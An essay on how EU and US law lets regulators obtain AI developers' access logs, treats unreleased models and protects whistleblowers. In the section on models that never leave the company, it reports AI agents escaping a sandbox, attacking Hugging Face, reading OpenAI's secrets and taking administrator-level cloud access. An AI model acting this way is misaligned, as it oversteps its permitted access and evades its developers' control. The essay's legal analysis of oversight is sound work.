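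The cloud provider's log of its technicians' access is the hardest record for regulators to get. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request information from the provider of a model, which here is the developer. If the cloud company also sells models, the Commission can question it only about those. An evaluation decision can cover the hosting infrastructure, but the developer can't admit an inspector to a building where it only rents space. If the developer's contract gives it no right to the log, it may receive a lawful order that it can't carry out. Article 101 penalises intentional or negligent failures, and a developer that signed such a contract knowing the rules could look negligent. The remedy is a clause that requires the cloud provider to deliver its access records within a few days of a regulator's request to the developer.

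American investigators can also go directly to the cloud provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over the customer data it controls, even if that data is stored abroad. The order must comply with federal law on stored communications, and guidance to federal prosecutors favours asking the customer first where practical.

However, the logs name London engineers and so contain personal data. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits when a company may give such data to a foreign authority on that authority's order alone, and the EU's Data Act sets similar limits for other data held in the EU. The operator of an Irish data centre might therefore resist an order that its American parent has to obey. The simplest solution is for the developer to keep its own complete copy of the logs in California, so that an American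 investigator has no need to approach Ireland. The developer would have to transfer the engineers' data there lawfully.

If the case involved theft, prosecutors and courts could demand the evidence. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let those in most member states order a service provider that operates in the Union to produce data, normally within ten days and wherever it is stored. These rules apply only to criminal cases, so if the engineer in London had just exploited a broken expiry setting to finish some work, the AI Office would have to wait for the developer's reply.

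None of these routes works if nobody kept the record. Amazon's cloud, for instance, shows a customer only 90 days of account events by default, and doesn't record who opened individual stored files unless the customer switches that on. A request dated 24 August would reach back only to 26 May and miss the access in March. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so it is sensible to keep logs of access to weights for five years, even where no rule sets a period.

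### Models that never leave the company

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released. The Next Web argues that the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act apply only once a model is on the market. Constantin similarly reports that lawyers think the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes from a sandbox reaches the real world without anyone having planned a test there, so its developer has good grounds for claiming the exemption. That would be an odd result, because the developer would lose the exemption by planning a test outside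 the laboratory.

The recitals, which explain the Act without creating duties, support both sides. Under Recital 97, models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital also excludes models used before release only for research and prototyping.

The Commission has a better argument that doesn't depend on the status of the research model. OpenAI also sells models, and it must secure those models and their infrastructure. The agents read some of OpenAI's stored secrets and, The Next Web reports, gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If that infrastructure held or protected the weights of a model on sale in the EU, the duty applied whether the intruder was a criminal, an employee or an unreleased AI. The Commission could also rely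 on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, if it was on the EU market in July. OpenAI has not published enough about its network for outsiders to tell how far the infrastructure argument applies.

If running a model is itself dangerous, the fact that it isn't on the market is a poor reason to exempt it. There is a case for exempting research, because developers try thousands of model variants, most of them harmless, and a duty to report each one would overwhelm the AI Office and slow useful work. A regulator could avoid this by covering only models above a capability threshold, or only those that run with tools and network access.

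The American state laws deal with this more directly by naming internal use as a risk that the developer must assess. A model can count as a frontier model because of the computing power used to train it, before anyone outside the company has used it. In Illinois, developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

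A summary written by the developer is weak evidence, and it may come late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Those six weeks could fall entirely between two quarterly reports. The paper recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It also proposes sending indicators of insider threats to regulators in confidence, which makes sense because a public list of who can access the weights would help a thief.

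SB 315 may also fail to cover models sent to outside testers. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines "deploy" to exclude giving a third party a model mainly for research, development or evaluation, so Anthropic is not deploying an unreleased model when it gives it to Irregular to test. A test on another company's servers may not count as the developer's "internal use" either, although the developer chose the test and supplies the model. An Illinois auditor could avoid this problem by treating the tester's sandbox as part of the developer's controls, since the risk begins with the developer's decision to send the model there.

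### Employees who report a broken control

Regulators can request only the records they know to ask for, but an employee may know that the program that revokes expired access has been failing for a month, or that a team switches off monitoring when it is in a hurry. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for reporting such problems. Senders can upload documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that reproduces the office's description.

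Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. It covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, so it can protect people at outside firms that run a developer's tests. The directive may do little for an engineer whom a Californian company dismisses in San Francisco, because a court there applies American law.

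SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team clearly qualifies, but a network engineer who happens to notice that a sandbox has an open connection may not. Contractors are not covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law.

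The wording of a developer's framework therefore affects how well its staff are protected when they report problems. If the framework commits the company to having two people approve all access to weights, an engineer who reports that one person has been approving requests alone is reporting a breach of law, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. If it commits the company only to "appropriate access controls", the engineer has to argue that a single approver is inappropriate, and can be less sure of protection.

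California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these requirements as Illinois going beyond California. Illinois does add the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and it amended its general whistleblower law to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. The firm also notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report suspected violations and specific dangers to public safety.

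An anonymous channel works only if the company can't tell who used it. When only three people know about a fault, a detailed report almost certainly reveals who wrote it. The monthly update at least gives the author a dated record that the company knew about the fault, which could later help prove both a violation and a motive for retaliation.

SB 53's protection for employees is also limited to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo, even one that works in the company's offices. Given the dispute over the employees OpenAI dismissed, a cautious engineer would do better to report a failed control to the state first and tell the evaluator only what the company's written rules allow.
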